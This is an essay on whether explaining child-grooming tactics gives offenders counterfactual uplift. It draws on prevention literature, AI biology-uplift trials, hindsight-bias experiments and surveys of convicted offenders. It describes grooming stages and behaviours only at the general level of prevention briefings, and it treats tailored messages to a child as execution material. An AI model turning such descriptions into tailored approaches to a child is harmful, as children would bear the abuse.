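# Does explaining child-grooming tactics help offenders?

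## What grooming is, and what it would mean for an explanation to help an offender

Child grooming is gaining a child's trust, and often the trust of the adults around the child, in order to abuse the child sexually and keep the abuse hidden. Child-protection organisations publish explanations of how it works so that adults can notice it in time. People also ask AI systems how grooming works. A parent might ask because a coach has started to seem too attentive. A would-be offender (someone who intends or is tempted to abuse a child, whether or not they have done so before) could ask in exactly the same words, and could also read any answer given to the parent in public.

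The worry that explaining grooming tactics helps offenders is reasonable, but we need to state it more precisely before evidence can test it. An explanation of something terrible doesn't necessarily make anyone more dangerous. That depends on how much a would-be offender gains from it beyond what they already had.

### Definition and broad stages

Prevention guidance mostly describes grooming as a sequence. *Understanding Grooming* (2025), a briefing paper publicly available online from the Australian child-protection organisation Bravehearts, gives five broad stages: the offender selects a vulnerable child, gains access to the child and isolates them, wins the trust of the child and people nearby, gradually accustoms the child to sexual content and touch, and, after the abuse, tries to continue it and keep it secret.

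The stages come from the Sexual Grooming Model, which the American psychologists Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic published in 2020. Their 2021 paper, *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, explains how they built it. They collected 77 behaviours from earlier literature, asked 18 experts to rate how relevant each was to grooming, and kept 42. The model therefore reflects what specialists agree to call grooming. The psychologists left checking it against what offenders had actually done for later work.

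Many cases don't follow the sequence. Online grooming can be swift or gradual, according to WeProtect, an international alliance against the sexual exploitation of children online. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* (Kaya and Erdem, 2026) describes an analysis of real online conversations in which some offenders built rapport slowly and others turned to sex at once. The review covers only 13 publications, so it is weak evidence of how common either pattern is. *Grooming and child sexual abuse in institutional contexts* (O'Leary, Koh and Dare, 2017), a review for Australia's royal commission on the subject, adds that abuse can begin without grooming and that grooming does not always end in abuse. An explanation of grooming therefore describes one route to abuse, which some offenders never take.

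Specialists have argued over the definition for at least twenty years. In *Sexual grooming of children*, Craven, Brown and Gilchrist (2006) reviewed three earlier definitions and criticised two for using the word "paedophile". The word is a clinical diagnosis that does not fit every offender, and using it lets relatives overlook a man who doesn't match their picture of a paedophile. Their own definition covered how an offender prepares the child, the adults and the surroundings. Winters and colleagues thought this went too far, because some offenders groom only the child. They also objected to words such as "compliance", which suggest that the child agreed.

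Winters and colleagues object to several older definitions that describe grooming as a deliberate plan. They found little evidence that it always is one, and they cite a suggestion that some offenders do not recognise their own sexual motive until late in the process. An offender who does not think he is grooming anyone has no reason to look up how to do it.

### Where ordinary affection ends

The hardest part of the dispute is how to tell grooming from normal kindness. Adults who are grooming children give them presents, play with them, praise them and offer to look after them, as kind adults do. Craven and colleagues wrote that "the only difference may be the motivation underlying the behaviour" and that grooming is much easier to identify after an offence than before one. Lawmakers face the same difficulty. O'Leary and colleagues note that grooming offences differ across Australia, but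 that guilt always depends on the adult's intent and a prosecutor need not show that physical abuse followed.

A definition of grooming that names particular acts misses offenders who do something else, while one that includes every kind of attention an offender might pay to a child also applies to innocent teachers and grandfathers.

Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2022), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, tried to measure the difference between grooming and ordinary behaviour. They gave the list of 42 behaviours to 411 adults who reported sexual abuse in childhood and 502 who did not. Survivors answered about the person who had abused them, and the others about a man they knew well when they were under 18, who could be a relative, a friend or acquaintance, or someone like a coach or teacher. Survivors reported an average of about 14 of the 42 behaviours, compared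 with about 7 among people with no history of abuse.

Thirty-eight of the 42 items differed between the groups, with the widest gaps in conduct involving sexual content, touch and secrecy. Charm, childlike games and rewards did not separate abusers from other men at all. Three items even ran the other way. People with no history of abuse were more likely to describe themselves as having been trusting children, and more likely to describe a man who had a good reputation or who worked with a youth organisation. (The last of these is partly built into the study, since the researchers had told a third of that group to pick someone from the community, such as a coach.)

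Survivors answered items worded to make them look for an abuser's purposes, while everyone else answered neutral versions of the same items, so some of the gap between the groups may come from wording and hindsight. The overlap is harder to explain away, since an ordinary childhood includes seven of the listed grooming behaviours.

That overlap probably explains some strange statistics. Winters and colleagues cite older studies in which 30 to 45 per cent of offenders used grooming, while Bravehearts cites a survey in which 99 per cent of survivors reported at least one of 42 grooming behaviours. One behaviour is a very low threshold. In Jeglic and colleagues' data, 77 per cent of people with no history of abuse reported having been a trusting child, which would be enough to meet it. The older 45 per cent figure, by contrast, comes from 97 imprisoned offenders, and Craven and colleagues suspect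 that it is too low because offenders who groom are less likely to end up in prison.

Many of the behaviours on any list of grooming tactics are things that kind adults also do. They become grooming when done for a sexual purpose, which a would-be offender already has.

### Uplift as a difference

An explanation helps a would-be offender if it makes them more likely to do harm than they would have been without it. This increase in probability is called counterfactual uplift.

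U = P(harm with the explanation) − P(harm without it)

Both probabilities are for the same person over the same period, say the next year. P(harm without it) is the probability of harm if the person lacks this one explanation but keeps their baseline, which is everything else they already know, can do or can easily find. People get this term wrong by assuming that the person would be ignorant without the explanation. For grooming, the baseline includes the charities' briefing papers, news reports of trials, a lifetime of dealing with children and their parents and, for some people, their own earlier offences.

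Suppose a man has a 20 per cent chance of abusing a child in the coming year, and reading an explanation of grooming does not change it. He is extremely dangerous, but the uplift from the explanation is zero. Now suppose that reading the same text raises another man's chance from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. He is still far less dangerous than the first man, but the uplift is two percentage points.

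U can be negative, because a would-be offender who learns how much the adults around a child know about grooming might give up. U also varies from person to person, since someone who has offended for years starts from a different baseline than someone who has never tried. Even if the average is near zero, a few people could gain a lot.

People often mistake other qualities of an explanation for uplift, most commonly how unpleasant it is to read. Reading about how an adult isolates a child is distressing, and survivors' testimony can be worse, but a reader's distress doesn't show how much an offender would learn. A dry technical detail could do more damage even if it upsets nobody.

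The quantity in the formula is uplift, not actionability. Material is actionable if someone can use it directly to cause harm, whether or not they could have got the same thing elsewhere. A message composed for a particular child is actionable, but supplying it gives almost no uplift to a would-be offender who could have written one just as good in five minutes. Anyone can judge whether a text is actionable by reading it, but judging uplift also takes knowledge of the reader and of the reader's alternatives. Actionability is still a fair warning sign because the two tend to go together, since material that nobody can act on seldom makes anybody more dangerous.

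Blame is a separate question from uplift. Someone who knowingly writes a plan for an abuser has done something wrong even if the abuser already had a better one. Someone who writes a prevention leaflet may be blameless even if one reader in a million misuses it, though the uplift is then above zero. The fact that an abuser could have found the information anyway is a good reason to think the uplift was small, but it is a poor excuse for knowingly helping him.

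### How researchers measure uplift in biology

Researchers studying biological weapons have gone furthest in measuring uplift, because AI companies and governments want to know whether a chatbot could help a novice make such a weapon. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asked whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. The baseline is therefore what the novice could do without AI.

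Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) of mid-2025. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the results did not know which group each sample came from.

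The design fits the formula. The group with AI gives the probability of success with help, and the internet group gives the probability without it. Because the division was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the internet group. That was four successes against five, too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The AI group did better at keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent against 55.3, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so a large part of the baseline was a free source that everyone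 already had.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is weak evidence of a small uplift and no evidence that uplift is zero.

It is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, assembling pieces of DNA, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and 27 of them used the wrong pieces in their last attempt. The models had often given bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

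The kind of task matters as much as the date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology problems that people solve entirely at a computer, where written advice is most of what a person needs. Novices with AI reached an accuracy of over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for novices who had only the internet.

Researchers also have to choose what "without" means, and their choices differ. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, uses internet access as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise that instead compared the AI company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a rival's model. That comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one more model,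 but a model could show no uplift over Kimi K3 and still provide a large uplift over the internet alone. The same choice arises when asking whether an AI system's account of grooming helps offenders, and for a general explanation, the fair comparison is a world in which the Bravehearts paper stays online.

All of these studies measure how well people do a task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines "capability uplift" the same way, as doing complex research work faster and with less expertise. To cause harm, a person must also want to do it, get the opportunity and avoid being stopped. A laboratory trial can leave these conditions out, but they are most of what anyone would want to know about grooming.

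### Why nobody can run this trial on grooming

Hong and colleagues could run their trial because they had made it safe. The volunteers were consenting adults who had completed safety training, and an ethics board had approved the protocol. The volunteers tried to produce a stand-in virus that laboratories use routinely, which carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Outside experts also considered whether publishing the results could do harm.

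To apply the same design to grooming, researchers would have to recruit people inclined to abuse children, explain grooming tactics to half of them, and count the children each half went on to abuse. No ethics board would or should approve this, because the children would bear all the risk and could not consent to it. A researcher who learned that a participant was getting close to a child would also have to step in, which would ruin the measurement.

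A harmless stand-in is hard to imagine. Researchers might ask ordinary volunteers to write a grooming plan, or to act one out on a simulated child, with and without access to an explanation. The exercise would give the volunteers practice and produce tailored material, meaning content made for use on a particular child, family or platform, or something close enough to adapt. Researchers would also learn very little about U, because a plan's score doesn't measure the probability that a child comes to harm, and volunteers with no wish to abuse a child are not the people in question. Motive matters less in an experiment on cells in a dish, which live or die regardless of why somebody is tending them.

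Even a trial that nobody objected to would be difficult because it would need so many participants. In another invented case, 1 per cent of participants would abuse a child during the study, and an explanation would raise that to 1.1 per cent. Researchers would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance.

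Comparing places that had an awareness campaign with places that did not would probably reveal little about whether explaining grooming helps offenders. Children often do not report abuse, or report it many years later, so recorded cases are a poor count of real ones. A campaign that taught people to notice grooming would also be likely to increase the number of reports, so a campaign that worked could look like a rise in abuse in the statistics.

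Researchers have run several trials on the protective side. Kaya and Erdem describe one with 856 adolescents in which, over six months of follow-up, a short lesson about online grooming reduced sexualised interactions with adults who had solicited them. Jeglic and colleagues summarise experiments in which students were randomly assigned to read different accounts of a person's behaviour around a child and judged how likely the person was to be an abuser. Because such studies don't require putting anyone in danger, researchers can test the benefits of explanations under controlled conditions, but they can only infer the harm.

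Researchers can infer whether an explanation helps an offender from a few kinds of indirect evidence. Self-report studies, in which offenders describe their own conduct in interviews or questionnaires, help show what offenders can do without an explanation, since a person who groomed children without reading one evidently did not need it. But O'Leary and colleagues warn that nearly all such studies draw on known or convicted offenders, who may differ from those nobody has caught. Evidence that would-be offenders look for advice suggests that some of them feel they lack something, although a person can want advice and gain nothing from it. Researchers can also put questions to AI systems and judge whether the answers are actionable, but these tests don't show whether the person asking could have managed without the answers.

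## Knowing how to recognise grooming and knowing how to do it

A parent who reads about grooming wants recognition knowledge, which lets someone notice it. A would-be offender who reads the same page may want execution knowledge, which makes someone better at grooming. People who defend publishing explanations usually say that readers gain plenty of recognition knowledge and very little execution knowledge.

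Both definitions depend on what a reader can do with the information, so the same sentence could meet both. Reading that offenders often befriend a child's parents might make a mother think again about a helpful neighbour, but it might conceivably give another neighbour the idea of doing the same. We therefore can't sort sentences about grooming into safe and dangerous ones, but we can ask what a particular reader could do after reading one that they couldn't do before.

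### Warning signs read backwards

The strongest objection to the distinction is that anyone can use a list of warning signs as instructions. Someone who wants to abuse a child can read the same list that parents read and copy the behaviour it describes.

This objection is stronger for grooming than for most dangers. Knowing that measles causes a rash doesn't help anybody spread measles, because the rash is an effect of the disease. The signs of grooming are mostly things the offender does, so a list of them looks like a set of instructions.

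Instruction in grooming helps an offender only if it teaches him something new. How much it helps then depends on whether it shows him how to groom effectively and whether it suits the child he has in mind.

A general list of grooming tactics contains very little that would be new to a man who wants to abuse a child. Read as instructions, the broad stages amount to getting close to a child, being liked and keeping the abuse secret, which he could work out from his own aim of abusing a child without being caught. Researchers also compiled the lists partly from what offenders had told them, so offenders as a group already knew some of the content. A man who has never offended might still learn something from a general list, and a more detailed one could contain something new.

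The warning signs that help parents most make poor instructions for offenders. In the survey by Jeglic and colleagues, 44 per cent of survivors reported that the man had told them not to tell anyone, compared with under 2 per cent of people with no history of abuse. A parent who hears of such a request learns a great deal, but an offender who reads about it learns nothing, because he already planned to hide the abuse. A behaviour is a good warning sign if abusers do it much more often than other men, whether or not it makes abuse more likely to succeed. The survey measured only how often each behaviour occurred.

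A list of warning signs turned into instructions is even less useful as a guide to grooming effectively. "Wins the trust of the family", for example, describes a result, and telling a man to win a family's trust doesn't explain how to do it. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that verbs such as "win" and "cure" name a success rather than an activity, and much of the vocabulary of grooming is like this.

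Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He argued that a person can learn any number of maxims about chess and still play badly. If skill consisted of consulting the right maxims, the player would need further maxims for choosing and applying those, and so on without end. On this view, reading true statements about grooming does not by itself make anyone good at it.

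In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. To know how to ride a bicycle, they argued, is to know of some way of riding that it is a way for you to ride. That might seem to rescue the objection, since facts can be written down. But they added that the rider has to grasp this fact in a practical way, the way someone does who can actually ride, and a reader doesn't get that from a sentence on a page. The two sides disagree about what skill is, but both can accept that reading a description is usually not enough to acquire it. (Whether grooming takes much skill in the first place, and whether practice improves it, are separate questions.)

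Philosophy is of little further help here, because some of the knowledge needed to do something is plain fact. A burglar who reads the combination of a safe can use it without practice. So an explanation that contains only facts can still be harmful if a reader can use any of them immediately.

An offender also has to fit the list to a particular child. Survivors reported only about a third of the listed behaviours on average, so grooming may look quite different from one case to the next, as Jeglic and colleagues note. Nobody can tell from the list which behaviours would matter to a particular child, or how that child's mother would react. An offender who knows the family learns this by being around them. Someone who supplies tailored material does this fitting for the offender, unlike the writer of a general explanation.

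An offender could also use a list of warning signs to learn what adults watch for, and so what to hide. This is a more serious worry, and logic alone can't settle it, because it depends on whether offenders change their behaviour to avoid known signs.

### What adults recognise before they know

An offender might learn something from a list of grooming tactics, but the adults around the child may lack the same information. Psychologists have tested this with short stories about a man and a child.

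Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *I Knew It All Along*, ran the first such experiment after the arrest of Jerry Sandusky, an American football coach who many people thought should have been caught sooner. They randomly assigned 526 undergraduates to read one of three versions of a story about a teacher who coached a boy's baseball team. In the first, the man showed common grooming behaviours. The second was identical except for a final paragraph saying he had been convicted of abusing 20 children, including the boy. The third replaced the grooming with ordinary conduct. Half of each group read that the man was the boy's uncle.

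Students rated the chance that he was a child molester from 0 to 100. The average was 17 for the innocent story and 31 for the grooming story. Students who knew about the conviction had to say what they would have guessed otherwise, and their average was 61. Knowing about the conviction added about 30 points, roughly twice as much as the grooming did. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that you would have predicted it.

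Students were also asked whether any of the man's behaviour seemed inappropriate. Among those who read the grooming story without the ending, 45 per cent named something when he was the boy's uncle and 59 per cent when he wasn't. With the ending, the figures were 69 and 81 per cent. Students most often named physical contact and time alone with children. They were much less likely to mention that he had chosen a vulnerable child or gradually built trust.

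Two other studies found the same hindsight effect in different participants. Scurich, Güney and Dietz (2022), in *Hindsight bias in assessing child sexual abuse*, found it among 371 jury-eligible adults who judged five interactions between an adult and children. *Retrospective Perceptions of Grooming in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse* (2022) also reports that people who knew abuse had occurred gave higher ratings.

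It is less clear whether people can recognise grooming beforehand. In a second experiment in *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, Winters and Jeglic (2016) gave each of 393 undergraduates one of six stories. One contained behaviours from every stage before the abuse, four contained behaviours from a single stage, and one contained none. On average, students rated the likelihood that the man was a molester at 17 for the full grooming story and 13 for the innocent one, and the ratings did not differ significantly across the six groups.

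The psychologists suggest that changes to the story may explain the conflict with their first result. They had removed some behaviours, including one of the most physical, and added others that were easier to overlook. The statistical test may also have contributed. Students' average ratings of how likely the man was to abuse the boy in future were 18 and 8, a wider gap, but the test compared all six groups at once and could have missed a real difference between two of them. The second experiment is therefore weaker evidence that people overlook grooming than its conclusion suggests.

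Both samples came from a college that specialises in criminal justice, and most of the students were about 20. In *Examining Parental Abilities to Recognize Sexual Grooming Behaviors of Child Sexual Abusers*, Steedman, Jeglic and Winters (2023) tested 420 parents and 445 people without children, and found that the parents were no better at recognising grooming. Both groups gave higher ratings when the story included sexual content and touch, or behaviours from every stage. People's confidence in their ability to recognise grooming did not predict how well they did. In *How Good Are Parents at Recognizing Grooming?* (2024), a podcast episode from the American child-protection organisation National Children's Alliance, Jeglic put their average confidence at about 70 per cent, while their ratings of the man stayed below the halfway point.

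Those low ratings aren't necessarily mistakes, though Jeglic takes them as a sign that people are bad at recognising grooming. To use invented numbers, if one coach in a hundred were an abuser and the conduct in the story were ten times as common among abusers as among other coaches, the right answer would be about 9 per cent, and the students who averaged 31 would have been too suspicious. Even the 17 for an innocent coach looks far too high, perhaps because the question itself made people suspect abuse. The gap between the ratings for grooming and innocent stories is better evidence of how well people recognise grooming than the level of either rating, and that gap is small for the less obvious behaviours.

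Grooming is also easier to recognise in a short story than in life, because the reader gets all the relevant behaviour in a page or so, while a parent sees fragments of it over months, from a man they may like. Scurich and Dietz, in *Psychological Barriers to the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse*, write that abuse is hard to see in advance partly because of halo effects, which lead people who think well of someone in general to interpret his particular acts favourably. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a study of six abuse cases in childcare settings in several countries, found that colleagues, families and children had thought well of most of the offenders. The offenders often won trust just by seeming professional and caring, and often kept it after somebody raised concerns.

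None of these experiments tested offenders, so they can't show directly that offenders know more than parents do. But an offender already knows his own intentions, which a parent has to guess from outward signs.

Hindsight bias probably also explains some of the appeal of the objection that warning signs can be read backwards as instructions. Readers of a page about grooming tactics already know that the acts it describes can lead to abuse, so presents and lifts home look like cunning techniques and the page seems to reveal secrets. Without the heading, most people would see the same acts as an uncle's kindness.

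### Recognition is a skill too

Recognising grooming takes judgement as well as knowledge of the tactics, and people don't reliably acquire that judgement by reading a list. The difference between recognising grooming and doing it is therefore not simply the difference between knowing facts and having a skill, so that distinction can't show that a published list would give parents everything they need and offenders nothing.

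In *Identifying Grooming of Children for Sexual Abuse*, Bennett and O'Donohue (2020) tested whether training helps people recognise grooming. They had 147 psychology students judge short scenarios as grooming, not grooming or unclear. One group then watched a 15-minute video of the sort of information people find online, including definitions and common techniques. A second group watched a video about using context to work out what an act is for. A third group had no training. All three groups then judged more scenarios.

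Students who had watched the video of online information correctly recognised innocent conduct as innocent 60 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for untrained students. They identified actual grooming 72 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for untrained students, a difference that could be due to chance in a study of this size. Most of their mistakes about innocent conduct were answers of "unclear", so the video left them unsure more often than it led them to accuse anyone. Students who had learned about function did better than the online information group, but not significantly better than untrained students.

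If 15 minutes of definitions and techniques doesn't make a willing student better at spotting grooming on paper, it seems unlikely to make a man much better at carrying it out on real people. The tasks are different, so this is only suggestive. The result also means that defenders of open explanation can't assume that parents who read a list will be able to protect their children.

Other evidence on teaching is more encouraging. The school lesson that Kaya and Erdem describe changed adolescents' behaviour. *Parental Involvement in Programs to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, a review of four decades of research, includes a study of a three-hour workshop for parents. The 135 parents knew more about abusers a month later, but the study had no comparison group. Some adults also lack basic facts. *Still unseen and ignored*, an Australian survey, found that 10 per cent of respondents did not believe,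 or were unsure, that manipulating a child into sending an adult a naked or semi-naked photo is grooming or sexual abuse.

### Four people who ask

A mother who asks whether her son's coach is behaving oddly needs to know how to recognise grooming, and above all which signs matter most. An ordinary coach may show several of the listed behaviours. But encouraging her son to keep a secret should worry her more than giving him several presents. In a study by Jeglic and colleagues, 32 per cent of survivors reported being encouraged to keep secrets, while none of the people with no history of abuse reported this about the coach, teacher or similar man they described.

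She also needs to know what to do, and she can act without deciding whether the coach is grooming a child. CHILD USA's *Grooming and Prevention* advises adults to look for clusters of signs and respond by tightening boundaries, for instance by ending private messages. A good coach can accept those boundaries. A would-be offender who asked the same question would learn that parents worry about secrets, which he must already suspect if he is keeping them.

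A novelist writing about an abuser has to convince readers, who respond to different things from a child. This takes detailed recognition knowledge: how a well-liked man comes to seem beyond suspicion, why a mother dismisses her doubts, and how obvious it all looks to the neighbours afterwards. Research on halo effects and hindsight is useful here, and none of it would help anyone approach a child. Dialogue is a harder case, because although a few lines in a scene do little harm, a long run of messages polished until they would persuade a real twelve-year-old would work just as well outside the novel. Those messages are execution material even if the author is sincere. The book can usually do without them, since a scene can follow the child or the mother instead of reproducing everything the man writes.

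Someone who trains teachers needs more detail than the mother does, because the job is to build a skill. Bennett and O'Donohue suggest giving trainees many contrasting examples, both grooming and innocent, with immediate feedback on each judgement. In a similar exercise for families, described in *From Vulnerable to Resilient*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 51 parents and 23 teenagers ten simulated online approaches and asked them to write both a risky reply and a safe one. Such material includes an adult's side of the conversation, so it is closer to teaching how to groom than any list of signs is. It still teaches recognition, because the trainer needs examples that are clear enough to judge and has no reason to make them more persuasive.

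Teachers also have to know how to respond. *Adult Sexual Misconduct*, a training programme listed on a US government school-safety site, covers both recognising questionable behaviour and responding to it. *The Real Red Flags of Grooming*, from the National Children's Alliance, recommends rules such as no unsupervised time alone with a child. Such a rule protects children even when no staff member has noticed anything suspicious.

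The last person wants a message to send to a child that will bring the two of them closer and that the child will keep from their parents. This is a request for execution rather than knowledge, because he could use the message without learning anything. Writing to a child is not suspicious in itself. A coach may want help telling the team that practice has moved, but he wouldn't mind the parents reading that message, while the man in this example needs them not to see his. Nobody needs a new message of that kind to recognise grooming. A mother who has found one on her daughter's phone already has an example, and needs help understanding it and deciding what to do next.

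## What offenders say about their methods and how they came by them

Researchers have been asking convicted abusers about their methods for decades, but these self-report studies contain surprisingly little about how the men learned them, despite a great deal about what they did.

### What 169 men in Queensland reported

The most useful study on this question is Smallbone and Wortley's *Child Sexual Abuse in Queensland* (2000), which reports on a survey of men serving sentences in the state for sexual offences against children. The Queensland Crime Commission, which investigated organised crime, partly funded the study. It wanted to know how far abusers worked together, so Smallbone and Wortley asked the men about their contact with other offenders.

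Field researchers approached 323 men one at a time, most of them in prison, and 182 agreed to take part. Each participant filled in a 386-item questionnaire in a private room and did not have to give his name. Of the 182, 169 admitted at least one offence, and 13 denied ever abusing a child or gave no information about it.

Smallbone and Wortley took this trouble over privacy because most of the earlier evidence came from men in treatment, who know that their answers can affect when they get out. The privacy seems to have worked at least in part, since the 169 men disclosed offences against 1,010 children, although their convictions concerned only 393. Smallbone and Wortley (2001) added in their summary of the results in *Child Sexual Abuse* that boys made up about half of the victims in the convictions but about 74 per cent of those the men disclosed.

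Men who are candid about how many victims they had may still be inaccurate about other things. Sixteen men filled in the questionnaire again about two months later, and their answers about what they did before an offence matched roughly 90 per cent of the time. Smallbone and Wortley think this suggests that few were knowingly lying, though they accept that consistent answers can still be wrong. Even that seems generous, because a man can repeat a lie, especially one he has practised since his trial, and the 16 came from the more cooperative half of the sample, who had agreed to further contact.

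Using a questionnaire rather than an interview probably made little difference to the answers. Kaufman, Hilliker and colleagues (1996), in *Sexual Offenders' Modus Operandi*, used both methods with prisoners, outpatients and victims, and got consistent information on most items. Where the answers differed, people usually disclosed more on the questionnaire, although prisoners disclosed more about threats and coercion in interviews.

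Comparing abusers' accounts with their victims' is a tougher check, and researchers who did this with a group of men on probation found that the two differed sharply. Self-report is therefore a poor guide to how much force or fear an abuser used. It is probably a better guide to whether he knew other offenders, though he may have reasons to hide that too.

### Methods that look like kindness

The Queensland men said that before an offence they mostly gave the child time, attention, affection and treats. They reported using threats and physical force much less often. Smallbone and Wortley point out that this conduct closely resembles good parenting, and they worry that parents will struggle to spot warning signs. The resemblance also makes it hard to see what a would-be offender would need to learn.

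Two older studies found broadly similar conduct but more coercion. Elliott, Browne and Kilcoyne (1995), in *Child Sexual Abuse Prevention*, interviewed 91 men from treatment programmes, probation, special hospitals and prisons. The men said they gained access by looking after children, won them over with gifts and games, and gradually accustomed them to sexual talk and touch. They also said they used anger, threats and force to keep the abuse going, so the resemblance to good parenting holds mainly for the early part. Nearly half said they had no bad feelings about what they had done.

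The other study, published in 1989, interviewed only 20 men and concluded that offenders have a special ability to identify vulnerable children. If so, some would-be offenders presumably lack that ability and might want help with it. But all 20 were offenders, so the study couldn't show whether the ability was special or whether most teachers and aunts can also see which children are lonely.

The choice of those 20 men is also a problem. The researchers picked men who were making good progress in treatment, hoping they would distort their accounts less, and each man's own therapist interviewed him. Patients in such programmes get credit for admitting what they did, so a man may describe himself as more calculating than he was because it sounds like insight. Many of the 20 still played down their coercion and violence, so their accounts could be distorted in both directions.

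In Queensland the men mostly described taking opportunities that were already there. About 45 per cent said they were friends with the parents of a child they abused, but only 29 per cent said they had made friends with parents to reach the child. About 20 per cent had abused children in an organisation they belonged to, and about 1 per cent said they had joined for that purpose. On average, the men were in their early thirties when they first abused a child. Smallbone and Wortley conclude that many were "opportunity-takers" rather than men with a long-standing sexual interest in children.

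That conclusion fits the men's criminal records, which don't suggest that they had studied grooming techniques. Most of those with earlier convictions had started with a non-sexual offence, most often theft. Wortley and Smallbone (2014), in *A Criminal Careers Typology of Child Sexual Abusers*, later analysed the records of 362 convicted men and found that 41 per cent were serving time for their first sexual conviction but had already been convicted of a non-sexual offence.

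The figures on planning are probably too low, though. It is easier to write "I gave in to temptation" on a questionnaire than "I spent a year getting to know her mother", and a man may come to believe that he only gave in to temptation. The gap between 45 and 29 per cent depends entirely on what the men were willing to say about their motives, which nobody else could check. Even so, 29 per cent is a large share to admit deliberate planning, and men who plan are more likely to read advice than men who don't.

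### Grooming without calling it that

Offenders' own accounts give some support to the suggestion that some of them don't realise they are grooming a child. In *Self-Reports of Grooming Behaviors in Adult Men Who Sexually Abused a Child*, Pruitt, Wolf and Leet (2023) surveyed 41 convicted men in group therapy in the United States. For each of eight categories of grooming, they described the category, asked whether the man had done anything of the kind, and then listed specific behaviours within it.

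When asked whether they had groomed the people and surroundings around the child, 41.5 per cent of the offenders said yes, but when they saw specific behaviours, such as building a good reputation or spending time with the child's carers, 87.8 per cent reported at least one. The gap was also wide for tricks and for coercion. There was no gap for physical force, which 12.2 per cent reported both times, perhaps because it is hard for a man who has used force to think of it as something else.

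Pruitt and colleagues suggest that some of the men were not conscious of what they were doing. One said he had not known what grooming was until treatment. If he was telling the truth, he had groomed before he knew the concept, so an article explaining it could not have made him capable of it.

The general question sounds more like an accusation than the specific ones, and Pruitt and colleagues accept that the wording may have caused some of the discrepancy. Courts, parole or probation services had also sent all the men to treatment, and most had been there for six months or less, when men have often not decided how much to admit. Whatever the reason, a general question about grooming misses many men who will answer yes to a specific one, and the same may be true of questions about where they got their ideas.

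### Who had talked to other offenders

Smallbone and Wortley asked the Queensland men about the time before they were first charged with a child sexual offence. Nearly 30 per cent had known of another offender, 8.6 per cent (about 14 men) had talked to one, and 3.7 per cent (about six) had become involved with a person or group who organised sexual contact with children.

More than nine in ten of the offenders had never discussed the subject with another offender, and they abused children anyway. This doesn't establish that offenders need no instruction, because the question covered only talking.

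An offender can learn methods without talking to anyone, for example from pornography, a book or his own earlier offences. Smallbone and Wortley did not ask offenders where they had learned their methods, and few other researchers have. Most of the other studies described here were designed to find out what offenders did, because parents and therapists wanted to know that.

Some offenders may have learned their methods by being abused as children. About 55 per cent of the Queensland men reported that someone had sexually abused them as children, as did just over half of the men surveyed by Pruitt and colleagues. One man in the American survey said his methods were exactly the ones an abuser had used on him. Pruitt and colleagues raise the possibility that this is common but leave the question open. If it is, many offenders would know some methods regardless of what anyone publishes. Childhood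 abuse can't explain how all offenders learned their methods, since nearly half of the men in each study reported no such abuse.

Smallbone and Wortley admit that the 8.6 per cent is also hard to interpret for the opposite reason, because they did not ask who the other offender was or what the two had discussed. A man might have been thinking of the person who abused him, a relative, or someone he met while serving an earlier sentence for burglary. Some of the 14 may never have received any advice.

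Another 141 men refused to take part. They resembled the participants in age and criminal record but had less education, and nobody knows whether they had more contact with other offenders. If they had talked to other offenders at twice the rate of the men who answered, the overall figure would rise from 8.6 per cent to about 12.5 per cent, so the refusals alone probably don't overturn the result.

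Men who were never caught could skew the findings more than men who refused to take part. If advice from other offenders helps men avoid arrest, those who received it are less likely to be in prison, where researchers can find them. A survey of prisoners would then underestimate how many offenders get advice, and would miss the men it had helped most. Comparing participants with refusers would not reveal this bias, because both groups had been caught.

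### Thirty men and about six hundred children

The men also varied widely around the average. Smallbone and Wortley grouped them by whether they had offended only against children they lived with or were related to, only against other children, or against both.

| Where they offended | Men | Average number of victims | Had talked to another offender before first being charged | Had joined others who organised abuse |
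|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only within families | 79 | 1.5 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Only outside families | 60 | 6.1 | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Both | 30 | 20.0 | 25.0% | 13.8% |
| All | 169 | about 6 | 8.6% | 3.7% |

The 30 men who had done both made up 18 per cent of the sample. They had abused an average of 20 children each, or about 600 in all, well over half of the total. They were also by far the most likely to have talked to another offender.

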